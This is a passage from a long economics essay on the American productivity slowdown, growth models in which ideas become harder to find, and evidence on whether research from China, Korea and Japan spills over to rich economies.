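The average adult's education rose by about one year per decade for most of the twentieth century. If a year of schooling raises earnings by about 6 percent, this added at most 0.6 percentage points to annual growth. Fernald and Jones estimate 0.4 with a more careful index. But Americans born after 1950 stayed in school only slightly longer than those born just before them, and the most recent generations have stayed no longer than the previous ones.

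Slower gains in schooling probably explain little of the growth slowdowns so far, and most of their effect should come in the coming decades. Average schooling in the workforce keeps rising long after young people stop getting more education than those before them, because each year's retirees have less education than the people who replace them, and Americans born in 1950 turned 65 only in 2015. The Bureau of Labor Statistics estimates that changes in the age, education and sex of the workforce raised effective labour by 0.5 percent a year in 1990–2000, 0.4 percent in 2000–07 and 0.5 percent in both periods since. These estimates cover more than schooling, so its contribution could still have declined somewhat.

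Another possible cause of the slowdown is the shift to services. Productivity is harder to raise in services such as haircuts and nursing than in factories, so an economy that moves from manufacturing to services will slow down even if no single industry does. Suppose productivity grows 2 percent a year in manufacturing and 0.5 percent in services. If manufacturing shrinks from 30 to 10 percent of the economy, overall growth falls from 0.95 to 0.65 percent. The effect is real but small, and it builds up over decades, so it can't explain the sudden fall in 1973. It also can't explain why growth recovered after 1995, since it would have lowered growth, or why manufacturing itself slowed.

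The measured slowdown does not appear to come mainly from growth that statisticians have missed, such as the value of free online services. Jones tests this with manufacturing, where measurement is easiest. If bad measurement were the main cause, manufacturing should have slowed less than the rest of the economy. Instead it slowed more. TFP growth in manufacturing fell from 1.6 percent a year in 1990–2003 to 0.4 percent in 2003–2021, while in private business as a whole it fell from 1.1 to 0.6 percent.

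This is good evidence that part of the slowdown is real. But manufacturing is only about a tenth of the American economy, so its 1.2-point fall directly accounts for at most a third of the 0.5-point fall overall. Most of the slowdown happened in other industries, some of which are hard to measure.

The better argument against mismeasurement is that too much output would have to be missing. For mismeasurement to explain the whole fall in growth after 2003, statisticians would need to have missed an extra 0.5 points of growth every year, or about 9 percent of business output by 2021. Free goods such as broadcast television existed before 2003, so the new ones would have to be worth that much more than the old ones. The 1973 slowdown would require far more missing output, because TFP growth fell by about 1.6 points, which over 22 years adds up to about 40 percent of output. Mismeasurement may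 explain part of the recent slowdown, but it can't plausibly explain the one in 1973.

The last explanation is that good ideas still appear but spread more slowly from the best firms to the rest. Economists at the OECD have found that the most productive firms in many industries pulled further ahead of their competitors after about 2000. If other firms have become slower to copy them, average productivity would lag even with no shortage of inventions. But a leading firm can also look more productive because it faces less competition and charges higher prices, and it is difficult to separate this effect from slower copying. The evidence also concerns recent decades, so it doesn't help explain the slowdown of 1973. Slower copying could also reduce the benefit of foreign research, because a firm that struggles to learn from its best domestic competitor will probably struggle to learn from foreign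 laboratories.

### The dates side by side

Here is American productivity growth next to the entry of the new research countries:

| Period | Growth in US output per hour | The newcomers |
|---|---|---|
| 1948–73 | 3.3% | Japan building up its research; China and India too poor to contribute |
| 1973–95 | 1.6% | Japan established and Korea growing; almost no science PhDs in China as late as 1978 |
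| 1995–2007 | 2.8% | China doing about 5 percent of the world's R&D in 2000 |
| 2007–19 | 1.5% | China closing in on the United States in R&D spending |
| 2019–25 | 2.2% | China and the United States about level |

China's entry into global research can't have caused the 1973 slowdown in American growth, which came almost three decades before China was producing much significant research. According to Jones, Tsinghua University in Beijing was producing more of the most cited tenth of papers in science, technology, engineering and mathematics than any other university in the world only by 2013–16.

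Timing alone does not rule out Japan as a cause of the slowdown, because it was building up its research workforce in the 1960s, just before growth slowed. But it is hard to see how ideas from Japanese laboratories could have made American workers less productive. Japanese competition might have hurt American firms, but that is a question about trade. Japan's own growth also slowed at the same time.

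The slowdown of the mid-2000s is harder to interpret because it does coincide with China's rise. The economist John Fernald dates the fall in TFP growth to about 2003, several years before the financial crisis, so the crisis didn't cause it. There are at least three possibilities. Import competition from China may have reduced innovation in rich countries. The decline may have had other causes, and China may have kept growth from falling further. Or Chinese research may have made little difference either way.

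Jones offers another possible explanation: research employment in rich countries grew more slowly after 2002. In Japan, its growth rate fell from 3.3 to 0.5 percent a year. How strong this explanation is depends on China. If Chinese researchers are counted in full, growth in the world total barely slowed, and the explanation is much weaker. If much of their work went into catching up, the effective number of researchers grew more slowly than the headcount and the explanation could still hold, but then Chinese researchers can't have been adding much to growth at the frontier at the time.

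Research also takes time to affect output. Companies invested heavily in computers for two decades before the productivity gains of the 1990s appeared (Fortune, 2026). If Chinese research takes similarly long, China's research in 2003 would have had no visible effect on American productivity that year, and its research from the 2010s would be starting to have an effect about now. Productivity growth has picked up a little since 2019, which is consistent with such a delay. But firms have also been investing heavily in AI and recovering from the pandemic, and the national figures can't separate these causes.

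## Why growth can stay flat while the number of researchers rises

The world's pool of researchers grew by roughly 3 or 4 percent a year for decades, while growth in the most advanced economies stayed level or fell. In Romer's 1990 model the growth rate rises with the number of researchers, so flat growth suggests that the added researchers contributed nothing. In semi-endogenous models each percentage gain in productivity takes more research than the one before, so the number of researchers has to keep rising just to stop growth from falling. The post-war record fits the semi-endogenous models better. Economists still disagree about how much harder ideas have become to find, and some think the main difficulty is turning ideas into growth.

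### When growth depends on the number of researchers

Romer's model contains an equation for the production of ideas. Let A be the stock of ideas, R the number of researchers (Romer weighted them by their human capital) and δ a constant for how good they are at finding ideas:

new ideas per year = δ × R × A

A appears on the right because researchers build on what others have found. In this equation, a researcher with twice as many earlier ideas to draw on produces twice as many new ones. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of the stock, g:

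g = δ × R

If the growth rate is proportional to the number of researchers and doesn't depend on the stock of ideas, doubling the number of researchers doubles the growth rate. For example, if a million researchers produce growth of 1 percent a year, two million produce 2 percent. A constant number of researchers keeps growth at the same rate forever.

Jones objected in 1995 that research had expanded enormously without raising growth. In the data Jones now uses, American research effort grew more than twentyfold between the 1930s and the 2000s, while TFP growth was stable or falling. If growth rose in proportion to research effort, as in Romer's equation, growth that began at 1 percent a year would have passed 20 percent.

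The equation also gives steady growth from a constant number of researchers only if the exponent on A is exactly one. If it were slightly lower, growth would keep slowing, and if it were slightly higher, growth would accelerate without limit. Jones's own model also depends on an exact proportion, because it assumes that population grows in proportion to its size. He defends this by arguing that people, like dividing cells, reproduce in proportion to their number. It is hard to think of a similar reason why new ideas should be produced in proportion to existing ones.

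### When ideas get harder to find

In Jones's alternative, past discoveries can make the next one harder, and Samuel Kortum and Paul Segerstrom published similar models in 1997 and 1998. Kortum treated research as a search for techniques, where a new one is useful only if it beats the best already found. If each attempt is a random draw, the tenth has a one in ten chance of beating the previous nine, and the thousandth has a one in a thousand chance of beating all those before it. To keep finding better techniques at a steady pace, researchers have to make attempts at an exponentially growing rate. In Segerstrom's model, each innovation raises quality by the same percentage but is harder to achieve than the last.

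All of these models lead to roughly the same equation:

g = R^λ × A^(−β)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| A | Stock of ideas |
| R | Number of researchers, counted worldwide because ideas cross borders |
| g | Growth rate of A |
| n | Growth rate of R |
| λ | Percentage rise in new ideas when R rises by 1 percent; below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work |
| β | Percentage fall in g, for a given R, when A rises by 1 percent |
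| σ | Percentage rise in income per person when A rises by 1 percent |
| γ | Degree of increasing returns, equal to σλ/β |

If β is 0 and λ is 1, the model reduces to Romer's. If β is 3, the same number of researchers produces an eighth as much growth once productivity has doubled, because 2 to the power of 3 is 8.

We can now work out how growth changes over time. When a quantity is a product of powers, its growth rate is the sum of the growth rates of its parts, each multiplied by its exponent. R grows at rate n and A grows at rate g, so:

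growth rate of g = λn − βg

Additional researchers push growth up through the term λn. Growth also pulls itself down through the term βg, because each gain in productivity makes the next one harder. Growth settles where the two are equal:

long-run g = λn / β

Income per person grows σ times as fast as the stock of ideas, so its long-run growth rate is σλn/β, or γn. If λ and σ equal 1 and β equals 3, γ is one third, and the number of researchers has to grow by 3 percent a year to keep income per person growing at 1 percent.

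In this model, growth normally stays steady while the number of researchers rises. Growth speeds up only if the number of researchers starts to grow faster, and the world's pool has not clearly done that. If the number of researchers had stopped growing, λn would have been zero. With β equal to 3, growth would then have fallen from 1 percent a year to half a percent in 33 years. This is the main theoretical reason to doubt premise 4 of the pessimistic argument, that growth would have been no lower without the newcomers.

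In the very long run, the number of researchers can't grow faster than the population, because the share of people doing research can't exceed 100 percent. A rising research share therefore raises the level of income but not its long-run growth rate, although the transition may last for many decades. Jones considers whether growth could come from better researchers instead of more of them. If each year of schooling makes a researcher 5 percent more productive, twenty years of schooling at least doubles a researcher's productivity. But the next generation, with the same twenty years, is no more productive than the last. Discovering talented people in countries where few could previously do research would likewise raise productivity by a large amount, but only once.

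### A single doubling of the number of researchers

Suppose λ is 1 and β is 3, and the number of researchers has been growing at 3 percent a year and productivity at 1 percent. The number of researchers then doubles overnight and keeps growing at 3 percent a year from its new level.

Growth jumps from 1 to 2 percent because there are twice as many researchers and ideas are no harder to find than they were the day before. Now λn is 3 percent and βg is 6 percent, so the growth rate begins to shrink by 3 percent a year, from 2 percent to about 1.94 percent after the first year. The decline slows as growth approaches 1 percent again.

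Jones gives a formula for the time growth takes to fall halfway back to its long-run rate: ln((initial rate + long-run rate) ÷ initial rate) ÷ (β × long-run rate). Here that is ln(1.5) ÷ 0.03, or about 14 years.

The equation for g gives the long-run gain in productivity. Once growth is back at 1 percent, R^λ × A^(−β) has returned to its old value, so A must have risen enough to offset the doubling of R. With β equal to 3, A rises by a factor of the cube root of 2, or 26 percent. The table compares this with Romer's model, where growth stays at 2 percent.

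| Years after the doubling | Growth rate, β = 3 | Productivity above its old path, β = 3 | Productivity above its old path, Romer's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0% | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | 1.6% | 8% | 11% |
| 25 | 1.3% | 15% | 28% |
| 50 | 1.1% | 21% | 65% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 25% | 172% |

After ten years the two models' predictions differ by only three percentage points, but after fifty years they are very far apart. So we could learn little about which model is right from a short boom after a burst of new research.

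These results depend heavily on β. The halfway times below are Jones's, for the same jump from 1 to 2 percent, and the long-run gains follow from the same reasoning as the 26 percent. (In each row, the number of researchers grows at whatever rate keeps long-run growth at 1 percent.)

| β | Years until growth has fallen halfway back | Long-run gain from doubling the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 203 | 32 times the productivity |
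| 1 | 41 | 100% |
| 3 | 14 | 26% |
| 5 | 8 | 15% |

A more realistic case than an overnight doubling of researchers is a lasting rise in their growth rate, say from 3 to 4 percent a year. With β equal to 3, long-run growth rises from 1 to 1.33 percent, but only half of that increase arrives in the first 21 years, so growth is then about 0.17 percentage points higher than without the change. American TFP growth has recently moved by more than a percentage point from one year to the next, so nobody could see an effect that small in the national figures.

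### How much harder have ideas become?

The best-known estimates come from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), which defines research productivity as the growth rate of productivity divided by the effective number of researchers. The effective number of researchers is R&D spending divided by the wages of skilled workers. Research productivity is constant under Romer's equation, but falls if ideas are getting harder to find.

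Research productivity in the American economy as a whole fell by half every 13 years, according to a study quoted in Shkliarevsky (2022), *Is Our Research Productivity in Decline?* The United States would therefore have had to double its research effort every 13 years to keep growth constant. Jones puts the corresponding β at about 3, assuming that λ is 1. At that value, research effort would have to double every 13 years to sustain productivity growth of about 1.8 percent a year, but only every 23 years to sustain growth of 1 percent.

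A β of 3 is high, and it implies that research has become harder in absolute as well as percentage terms. When β is 1, each researcher adds the same absolute amount to productivity every year, which is a shrinking percentage of a growing total. When β is above 1, even the absolute amount falls. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* asks why constant percentage growth should be the benchmark. This objection has some force where β is small, since researchers there still add more in absolute terms each year, but it has much less force for the economy as a whole if β is near 3.

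Bloom and colleagues also looked at individual technologies, because TFP reflects much besides ideas and whole-economy figures can therefore mislead. Their best example is Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. The industry kept up this pace, equal to growth of 35 percent a year, for some forty years from 1971, but it needed 18 times as much research at the end as at the beginning. If Romer's equation had held, the growth rate of chip density would also have risen 18-fold, to more than 600 percent a year.

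The research needed to double chip density rose 18-fold while twenty doublings made chips about a million times denser, so ideas got harder to find quite slowly relative to the progress made. The β for chips is therefore only about 0.2, the lowest that Bloom and colleagues found. For corn and soybeans, β is around 6 or 7 because yields rose much more slowly. Bloom and colleagues also studied cotton, wheat, deaths from cancer and heart disease, and the sales and R&D records of individual companies. β was above zero in almost every case and averaged about 3.

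A larger talent pool is therefore worth much more in some fields than in others. Doubling the number of corn researchers would eventually raise yields by 10 to 12 percent, while doubling the number of chip researchers would eventually make chips 32 times denser, if the same β continued to apply. Foreign companies such as Samsung in Korea and TSMC in Taiwan contributed to the 18-fold increase in chip research, and without them density would probably not have kept growing at its old rate.

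Böing and Hünermund applied the same method to firms in China and Germany and found falling research productivity there too. The blog Nintil and Shkliarevsky cite their work as a sign that the problem extends beyond the United States. The German result is more informative, because we would expect some decline in China as its catch-up growth ends.

If the newcomers to world research produced nothing useful, the ratio of growth to researchers would fall even if ideas had not become harder to find. But Bloom and colleagues found a steep fall when they compared American growth with American research alone, which excludes Korean and Chinese laboratories. At the rate of dilution that Ekerdt and Wu estimate, less able recruits could explain some of the American decline, but probably not most of it.

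### Disputes over the measurements

Alexey Guzey, who wrote the most detailed criticism of Bloom and colleagues, thinks TFP should never be used to measure innovation. According to Shkliarevsky's summary, Guzey also argues that one can't infer a general trend in research from a handful of industries, and concludes that "we don't really know" whether research productivity is falling.

The complaint about TFP is partly right, as the decline in Italy and Spain showed. Chip density, crop yields and death rates avoid this problem but are open to Guzey's other objection. Researchers can track a technology over forty years only if it existed forty years ago, so the cases are mostly mature ones. New fields where ideas are easy to find may open up as old ones are exhausted. Evidence from single technologies therefore can't establish what is happening to research as a whole, and evidence for the whole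 economy depends on TFP.

Nintil also disputes the choice of firms in the Moore's Law case. Much of a chip company's research has little to do with transistor density, so the 18-fold increase depends on whose research we count. But only a very large error would change the conclusion. If the true increase was ninefold, β would be about 0.16 instead of 0.2.

An error in the whole-economy count would matter more. In the model, β equals λ times the growth rate of researchers, divided by the growth rate of productivity. Suppose research grew by 2 percent a year instead of 3, because early surveys missed informal research or because the average researcher became less able. With λ equal to 1 and productivity growing at 1 percent, β would be 2 and γ one half. Doubling the pool would then eventually raise productivity by 41 percent instead of 26. So if the official counts exaggerate the growth of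 research, each true addition to the pool raises productivity by more than the standard estimate.

### Research spread over more products

Some economists tried to save Romer's insight by changing one assumption. In models that Dinopoulos and Thompson, Peretto, Young and Howitt published in 1998 and 1999, the number of products rises as the economy grows, and growth depends on the number of researchers per product. If a million researchers work on 10,000 products, each product has 100 researchers. If both numbers double, each product still has 100, and growth stays the same. In these models, growth stays flat because researchers are spread over more products, not because ideas have become harder to find.

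In product-proliferation models, a growing talent pool does not by itself raise the growth rate, because a larger world economy also has more products. But a rise in the share of people or spending that goes to research raises the growth rate permanently. In a semi-endogenous model, the same rise would increase the level of income but not its long-run growth rate.

Ha and Howitt (2007), in *Accounting for Trends in Productivity and R&D*, tested semi-endogenous and product-proliferation models on American data from the early 1950s onward. The growth rate of R&D had fallen to a third of its earlier level, yet TFP growth showed no lasting trend. In a semi-endogenous model, slower growth in research should eventually slow productivity growth. They also tested for cointegration, a stable long-run relationship between series, and did not find the one that the semi-endogenous model implies. Madsen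 (2008), in *Semi-Endogenous Versus Schumpeterian Growth Models*, compared the models on international data and also favoured product proliferation. So did Saunoris (2011), in *An empirical note on R & D growth models with regional implications*, using American data from 1960 to 2007.

These tests are weaker than they look. Fifty years is a short period for testing a long-run relationship, especially when a change in research can take decades to have its full effect, and later tests with other statistical choices have favoured the semi-endogenous model. American TFP growth has also varied so much since 1973 that a test may miss a trend even if there is one. Most of Ha and Howitt's data predate the slowdown since about 2003, which coincided with slower growth in American research employment, as a semi-endogenous model would predict.

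How well product-proliferation models fit the American evidence also depends on how research effort is measured. R&D spending was a fairly stable share of GDP in the second half of the twentieth century, which fits these models because stable research effort per product should give stable growth. But the share of American workers who do research tripled after 1960, which the models imply should have caused a large and permanent rise in growth that did not occur. The spending share has also risen since the end of the century, but growth has not returned to its rate in the early 2000s.

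Jones describes the case studies of individual technologies as partly an answer to this literature. If research productivity fell only because researchers were spreading out over more products, it should have stayed constant within any single product. But it also fell for corn, a single product, where the arrival of video games and statins does not spread the measured research more thinly. What counts as one product is debatable, since seed companies sell many varieties, but it would be strange if the number of varieties explained the decline in chips, crops and medicine alike.

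### More patents, but no faster growth

Romer wrote in 1990 that recent history offered no evidence that discovery becomes harder as the stock of knowledge grows. *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) argues that recent history still offers little evidence of this. Bloom and colleagues compared research effort with productivity growth. Fort and colleagues examined the links from research to ideas and from ideas to growth separately, to find which had weakened.

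One study matched American patents to confidential Census records on nearly all private employers outside farming from 1977 to 2021. The data show the familiar pattern of R&D rising about threefold while growth in sales per worker stayed roughly flat. But the number of patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of R&D rose to about 1.5 times its initial level. That ratio fell among companies listed on the stock market, which earlier studies relied on. Listed companies account for a shrinking share of patents, as does manufacturing, which went from over 70 percent in the 1970s to 30 percent in the 2010s.

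Firms also came to get more patents from increasing their research. In the late 1970s, a firm that doubled its R&D could expect about 20 percent more patents, and by the 2010s about 39 percent more. The elasticity, which is the percentage rise in patents for a 1 percent rise in R&D, went from 0.26 to 0.48. Doubling R&D yields far less than double the patents, so returns to adding research within one firm still diminish strongly, though less than they did.

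The link from patents to growth did not weaken either. In 1977–82, sales per worker grew 1.2 percentage points faster at firms whose stock of patents grew 10 points faster. By 2012–17 the figure was 3.7 points. But the growth that all patenting firms had in common, whatever their own patents, size or age, declined. Fort and colleagues suggest that firms may now benefit less from one another's ideas, perhaps because large firms have become better at shutting out competitors, but they do not test this directly.

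Fort and colleagues' results are evidence about β only if patents are a fair count of ideas. A change in the law or in company strategy could lead firms to patent more without inventing more. The researchers therefore repeated the exercise with citations from other firms and with a measure of breakthrough patents, and got broadly similar results. Patents have also become better predictors of growth over time, whereas one would expect the opposite if each patent represented less invention. The firm-level estimates are still correlations and don't establish that patenting causes growth, because a firm with a promising new market may both patent more and sell more. Many ideas also never become patents, and those may be getting harder to find even if patentable ones are not.

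A larger difficulty is that patents per dollar are not the same as research productivity. In the semi-endogenous model with λ equal to 1, the number of new ideas per researcher is A^(1−β). If β is between 0 and 1, this number rises as knowledge accumulates, even though each percentage point of growth takes more and more research. A rise in patents per dollar is therefore compatible with a mild version of the view that ideas are getting harder to find, but hard to reconcile with a β of 3, which implies that ideas per researcher should have fallen steeply. Fort and colleagues add that the growth rate of the total stock of patents has also risen, though with large swings, which counts against even the mild version.

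Another Census working paper, *The Rising Returns to R&D* (2025), finds that the return on R&D in American manufacturing rose sharply between 1976 and 2018, but that R&D also went out of date faster. This suggests one way research could become more effective for firms without raising overall growth. If a firm's new design wins customers by making a rival's design worthless, the firm earns a good return on its research, but the economy gains only the difference in quality between the two designs.

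If Fort and colleagues are right, the newcomers to world research may have produced plenty of ideas that did little for frontier growth. An essay in the magazine Asterisk describes this as ideas becoming harder to sell. In that case, the return on a larger talent pool depends on removing the barriers between an invention and its wide use. If Bloom and colleagues are right, growth would have been slower without the additional researchers. The Economic Innovation Group, where Goldschlag works, says that on this view all we need for rapid productivity growth is to add even more researchers. With a β near 3, that is true only if we keep adding them in ever larger numbers. A one-off addition, however large, raises the level of productivity but not its long-run growth rate.

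## Whether ideas from Korea, China and India reach rich economies

Premise 2 of the pessimistic argument, that rich economies draw on the whole world's research, is partly true. Foreign research raises productivity, and American inventors rely heavily on foreign science. But most of the evidence concerns ideas from the United States, Japan and Western Europe. In the few direct studies of Chinese research, Americans use it less than comparable work from other countries. That shortfall is probably too small to explain why so many new researchers have had so little visible effect on American growth.

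### Catching up, adding to the frontier, and being used abroad

A rising number of Chinese papers and patents could mean that China is catching up, that it is adding new ideas to the world's stock, or that other countries are using those ideas, but only the last helps American workers.

Foreign technology has helped China catch up. Ma and Zhang (2025), in *How do Multinationals Impact China's Technology?*, used patent data to model how technology passed from foreign companies to their Chinese subsidiaries and on to local firms. They estimate that the stock of ideas owned by China would be 30 percent smaller without these flows. Choi, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *The Dynamics of Technology Transfer*, found that Chinese firms gained in industries with more American joint ventures in China, while firms in the United States did worse. In their model, a ban on such ventures from 1999 would have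 made Americans 1.2 percent better off, because the ventures strengthened Chinese competitors. These results are evidence that ideas flowed into China, but they don't establish whether ideas also flowed from China to rich economies.

There is good evidence that China and Korea now add to the frontier as well. *Paper Tiger?* (Qiu, Steinwender and Azoulay, 2024) reports that China's share of articles in leading science journals rose from 1.1 percent in 2000 to 25.8 percent in 2021. *Chinese Sputnik Moments?* (Lerner, Narain and colleagues, 2026) examines Chinese patents in technologies that the US Department of Defense considers critical. It found that their quality, on four measures based on the patents' text, did not decline relative to American patents as their number rose. Fewer than one in ten of the Chinese patents involved an inventor with American training or experience, so returning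 emigrants can't account for most of them. Aslam, Coelli and colleagues (2018), economists at the International Monetary Fund (IMF), report that Korea had joined the top five countries in several industries by its stock of patents or R&D, and was especially strong in machinery and in electrical and optical equipment.

A new idea can reach a rich economy through published papers, patents, imported machines or migrants (covered in the next section).

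### How economists measure the flow of ideas

Nobody can watch an idea cross a border, so economists estimate how much foreign research is available to a country and check whether countries with more of it do better. Eugster, Ho and colleagues (2018), in *International Knowledge Spillovers*, another IMF study, set out the formula that most of this work uses:

available foreign knowledge = φ₁R₁ + φ₂R₂ + φ₃R₃ + …

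Each R is one foreign country's research stock, meaning its past R&D spending with older spending given less weight. Each φ is the share of that stock that the home country can use. Suppose Germany has a stock of $500 billion, of which 20 percent is usable, and Korea has one of $200 billion, of which 10 percent is usable. Together they supply $120 billion of usable foreign knowledge. The hard part is estimating φ, for which economists have used three kinds of data.

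In 1995 David Coe and Elhanan Helpman used import shares to weight foreign research. If a country buys a large share of its imports from Germany, they give German research a large weight, since imported machines carry their designers' ideas. But a lot of trade carries no new technology, as Aslam and colleagues point out. Ideas also travel without goods, as when an American chemist reads a Chinese paper.

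Jonathan Eaton and Samuel Kortum studied where inventors take out patents. Patenting abroad costs money, so a company usually does it only where it expects the invention to be valuable. *Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) applies this idea to China, treating Chinese applications at the American, European and international patent offices as outflows of knowledge. But an application abroad mainly shows that the owner wants to sell there or keep rivals away. It doesn't show that anyone there learned from the invention.

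Patent citations come closest to showing that an idea was used, because a patent has to refer to the earlier inventions it builds on. But patent examiners add some of the references, so the inventor may never have seen the cited work. Patents also cover services and software poorly, because firms in those industries often rely on copyright or secrecy. Chinese data are particularly hard to use. According to *The Growing Self-Reliance of Chinese Innovation* (2026), citations in patents filed in China are biased towards papers in Chinese, and the patents that Chinese inventors also file abroad are only about 1 percent of the total. Eugster and colleagues add that Chinese policies to promote patenting increased the number of applications and lowered their average quality.

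All three methods also fail to fully measure the benefit from ideas built into imported products. A hospital that buys a foreign drug or a firm that buys a foreign battery benefits from the research behind the product without citing anything. Trade data record the purchase but not how good the idea was.

### What foreign research adds to productivity

Eugster and colleagues first used citations to estimate a gravity equation, which uses distance, language and differences in technology to predict how often inventors in one country cite those in another. Between 1995 and 2014, knowledge flowed to the same industry in another country at about 15 percent of its intensity at home. The figure stayed at about 20 percent for advanced economies and rose from 10 to 16 percent for emerging economies. A national border cut the flow roughly in half, and a difference in language cut it further.

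They then compared industries in 27 countries. A 1 percent rise in available foreign research was associated with 0.35 percent more patents, against 0.45 percent for a 1 percent rise in the industry's own research. The effects on TFP, in nine mostly advanced countries, were 0.05 percent for foreign research and 0.06 percent for the industry's own. For the same percentage increase, foreign research was therefore about 80 percent as effective as domestic research, but 1 percent of the foreign stock is usually much more money than 1 percent of a country's own.

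These results support the claim that ideas cross borders, but they barely test whether ideas flow from newcomers such as China and Korea to the leading economies. The main estimates include only the United States, Japan, Germany, France and the United Kingdom as sources of knowledge. These five produced about three quarters of international patent families (inventions patented in at least two offices) between 1995 and 2014. China and Korea had reached 16 percent by 2014, but the main estimates include them only as recipients and don't include the United States as a recipient at all. When Eugster and colleagues allowed every country to be a source, they found that knowledge spread less from the other countries than from the five leaders. Aslam and colleagues, who used the same approach, treated spillovers from China and Korea to the old leaders as a future possibility.

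Japan is the exception among the newcomers, because by the 1990s it was one of the countries others learned from most. The best evidence comes from *Global Innovation Spillovers and Productivity* (Berkes, Manysheva and Mestieri, 2022). They sorted more than 110 million patents from around the world into 164 fields, grouping technologies in which the same people tended to invent, and traced who cited whom.

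International patent citations have risen a great deal since the 1990s, and most of the increase was in citations to American and Japanese patents in computing, information processing and medicine. After 2000, patents from countries other than the United States and Japan cited foreign inventions more than twice as often as domestic ones. German and British patents came to cite mostly foreign inventions, while American and Japanese patents still mostly cited patents from their own countries. Korea's share of patents in the leading fields rose after 1995.

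Rich, fast-growing industries can afford to patent more, so Berkes and colleagues measured the effect on productivity by predicting each industry's patenting from events abroad. Suppose Dutch makers of medical devices had long cited American computing patents. If American computing then grew rapidly, the method would predict more Dutch medical patents, whatever was happening in the Dutch economy. They compared these predicted increases with growth in output per worker from 2000 to 2014 and found that one standard deviation more patenting raised annual growth by 1.1 percentage points. The effect on TFP growth was similar.

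One standard deviation is a very large change, comparable to moving from the Canadian to the American level of pharmaceutical innovation in 2000, according to an article on VoxEU. If Mexico had innovated in computers and electronics at the American level that year, output per worker in that industry would have been 3.1 percent higher.

The 1.1 points measure the value of innovation that foreign ideas set off in the receiving country, which is good evidence that foreign ideas matter. But they exclude any contribution from China, which makes the estimate more reliable but less useful for our question. Berkes and colleagues left China out because its patent count soared after a 2008 change in the law, while the number of Chinese inventions patented jointly in the United States, Europe and Japan did not show the same jump.

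### What would it cost to cut off Chinese research?

Another IMF team, Barrett, Hansen and colleagues (2021), estimated in the October *World Economic Outlook* what the world would lose if American and Chinese scientists stopped building on each other's work. They tracked basic research through patents' citations of scientific articles, and applied research through patents' citations of other patents. Basic research spread further than applied research. A 10 percent increase in the foreign basic research available to a country raised its productivity by about 0.6 percent, compared with 0.3 percent for the same increase in its own basic research.

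The 0.6 percent comes from multiplying two estimates. Patenting rises by 1.36 percent when available foreign basic research rises by 1 percent, and productivity rises by 0.044 percent when the stock of patents rises by 1 percent. A 10 percent rise in foreign basic research would therefore raise productivity by 10 × 1.36 × 0.044, or about 0.6 percent. The estimated effect of foreign applied research on patenting was negative, but too imprecise to be sure of its direction.

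Barrett and colleagues simulated a complete scientific split by setting citations between the two countries to zero, which reduced the foreign research available to each. In the simulation, worldwide patenting fell by 4.4 percent and world productivity by 0.8 percent. They called the example "purely illustrative" and thought the true loss was probably larger, because they assumed that no third country would be affected and ignored later knock-on effects.

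We should be careful about the 0.8 percent for other reasons. The chapter's own figure of 0.044 implies that a 4.4 percent fall in patents would reduce productivity by only about 0.2 percent. Weighting countries by GDP for one result and by patents for the other might explain some of the difference, but probably not all of it. The margins of error on the effect of foreign research are also wide.

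Even at face value, 0.8 percent is small. It is a level effect worth less than half a year of growth at 2 percent, or 0.04 percentage points a year over twenty years. It also includes the loss to China, which has relied on American science more than the United States has relied on Chinese science. On this evidence, Americans had gained very little from Chinese basic research by the late 2010s.

However, the estimate is probably out of date. Barrett and colleagues found that patents most often cite scientific articles that are about eight years old. Patents from the 2010s therefore drew largely on science from the 2000s, when China did a small part of the world's research. The same calculation for patents from the late 2020s could give a considerably larger number.

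### How much the United States uses foreign science

Tracing citations further back suggests that the United States relies on foreign ideas more than its patents' direct citations indicate. Those go mostly to other American patents, which makes the country look less reliant on foreign ideas than others are. Esposito (2026), in *Global Science Sustains U.S. Innovation*, started with papers funded by the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main American funder of basic science outside medicine, and followed successive citations until he reached a patent. He found such a path for 360,419 NSF-funded papers, and the typical path took three steps and eight years.

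Most paths began in the United States, as expected given who paid for the research, and 61.5 percent ended in a patent with an American inventor. But authors outside the United States wrote 56 percent of the papers in between. For example, a discovery in Illinois might lead to follow-up work in Germany and China before a company in Boston patents something based on it.

Esposito then deleted citations that crossed the American border and rerouted each path along the shortest remaining route to a patent. Deleting half of these citations reduced the number of paths ending in American patents by 11 percent, and deleting all of them reduced it by 16 percent. Innovation productivity, which he defined as the number of these paths per American paper along the way, fell by 9 percent and 50 percent respectively.

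Much of the 50 percent figure is arithmetic. American authors wrote about 55 percent of the intermediate papers on paths to American patents. If they had to write all of them, the number of paths per American paper would fall by about 45 percent even if every path survived at its old length. The 50 percent figure therefore mainly reflects the fact that foreigners do nearly half of the intermediate work. The 16 percent figure is a better guide to lost inventions, but the simulation assumes that nobody would write a new paper to replace a missing foreign one, which overstates the loss. It also leaves out inventions that started with foreign research, which understates the loss.

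This is still strong evidence that the United States could not ignore research abroad, but it doesn't show how much of that research came from the newcomers. Europe, Britain, Canada, China and the rest of East Asia all contributed, and Esposito's simulations cut them all off together.

### Do Americans use Chinese research as much as other research?

The most careful test comes from chemistry, where China is unusually strong. Qiu, Steinwender and Azoulay (2025), in *Who stands on the shoulders of Chinese (Scientific) Giants?*, asked whether American chemists cite Chinese articles as often as equally good articles from other countries. They selected the 1 percent of senior authors who published most in 31 leading journals between 2000 and 2018. They then excluded those based in the United States, which left 751 scientists, of whom 156 worked in China.

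The researchers paired each Chinese article with articles by non-Chinese authors from the same journal and year, with similar numbers of authors and citations. They measured quality by citations from outside the United States, because they wanted to explain American citations. They gave less weight to citations from an author's own country where these were abnormally common. This left 6,905 Chinese articles and 9,287 comparison articles.

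Next they looked for American papers that could reasonably have cited each article, using an algorithm that finds papers on closely related topics in PubMed, a large research database. This produced 188,753 pairs of an article and a later American paper on a similar subject. The American paper cited the article in 3.2 percent of the pairs. For Chinese articles the rate was about 0.9 percentage points, or 28 percent, lower.

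Hostility to Chinese people doesn't seem to be the reason, because scientists with Chinese names who worked outside mainland China suffered no citation discount. Training in the United States cut the discount by more than half, and American authors with Chinese names cited Chinese articles at about the normal rate. Qiu and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that American chemists know less about what Chinese laboratories are doing. They found no sign that the discount shrank over the period.

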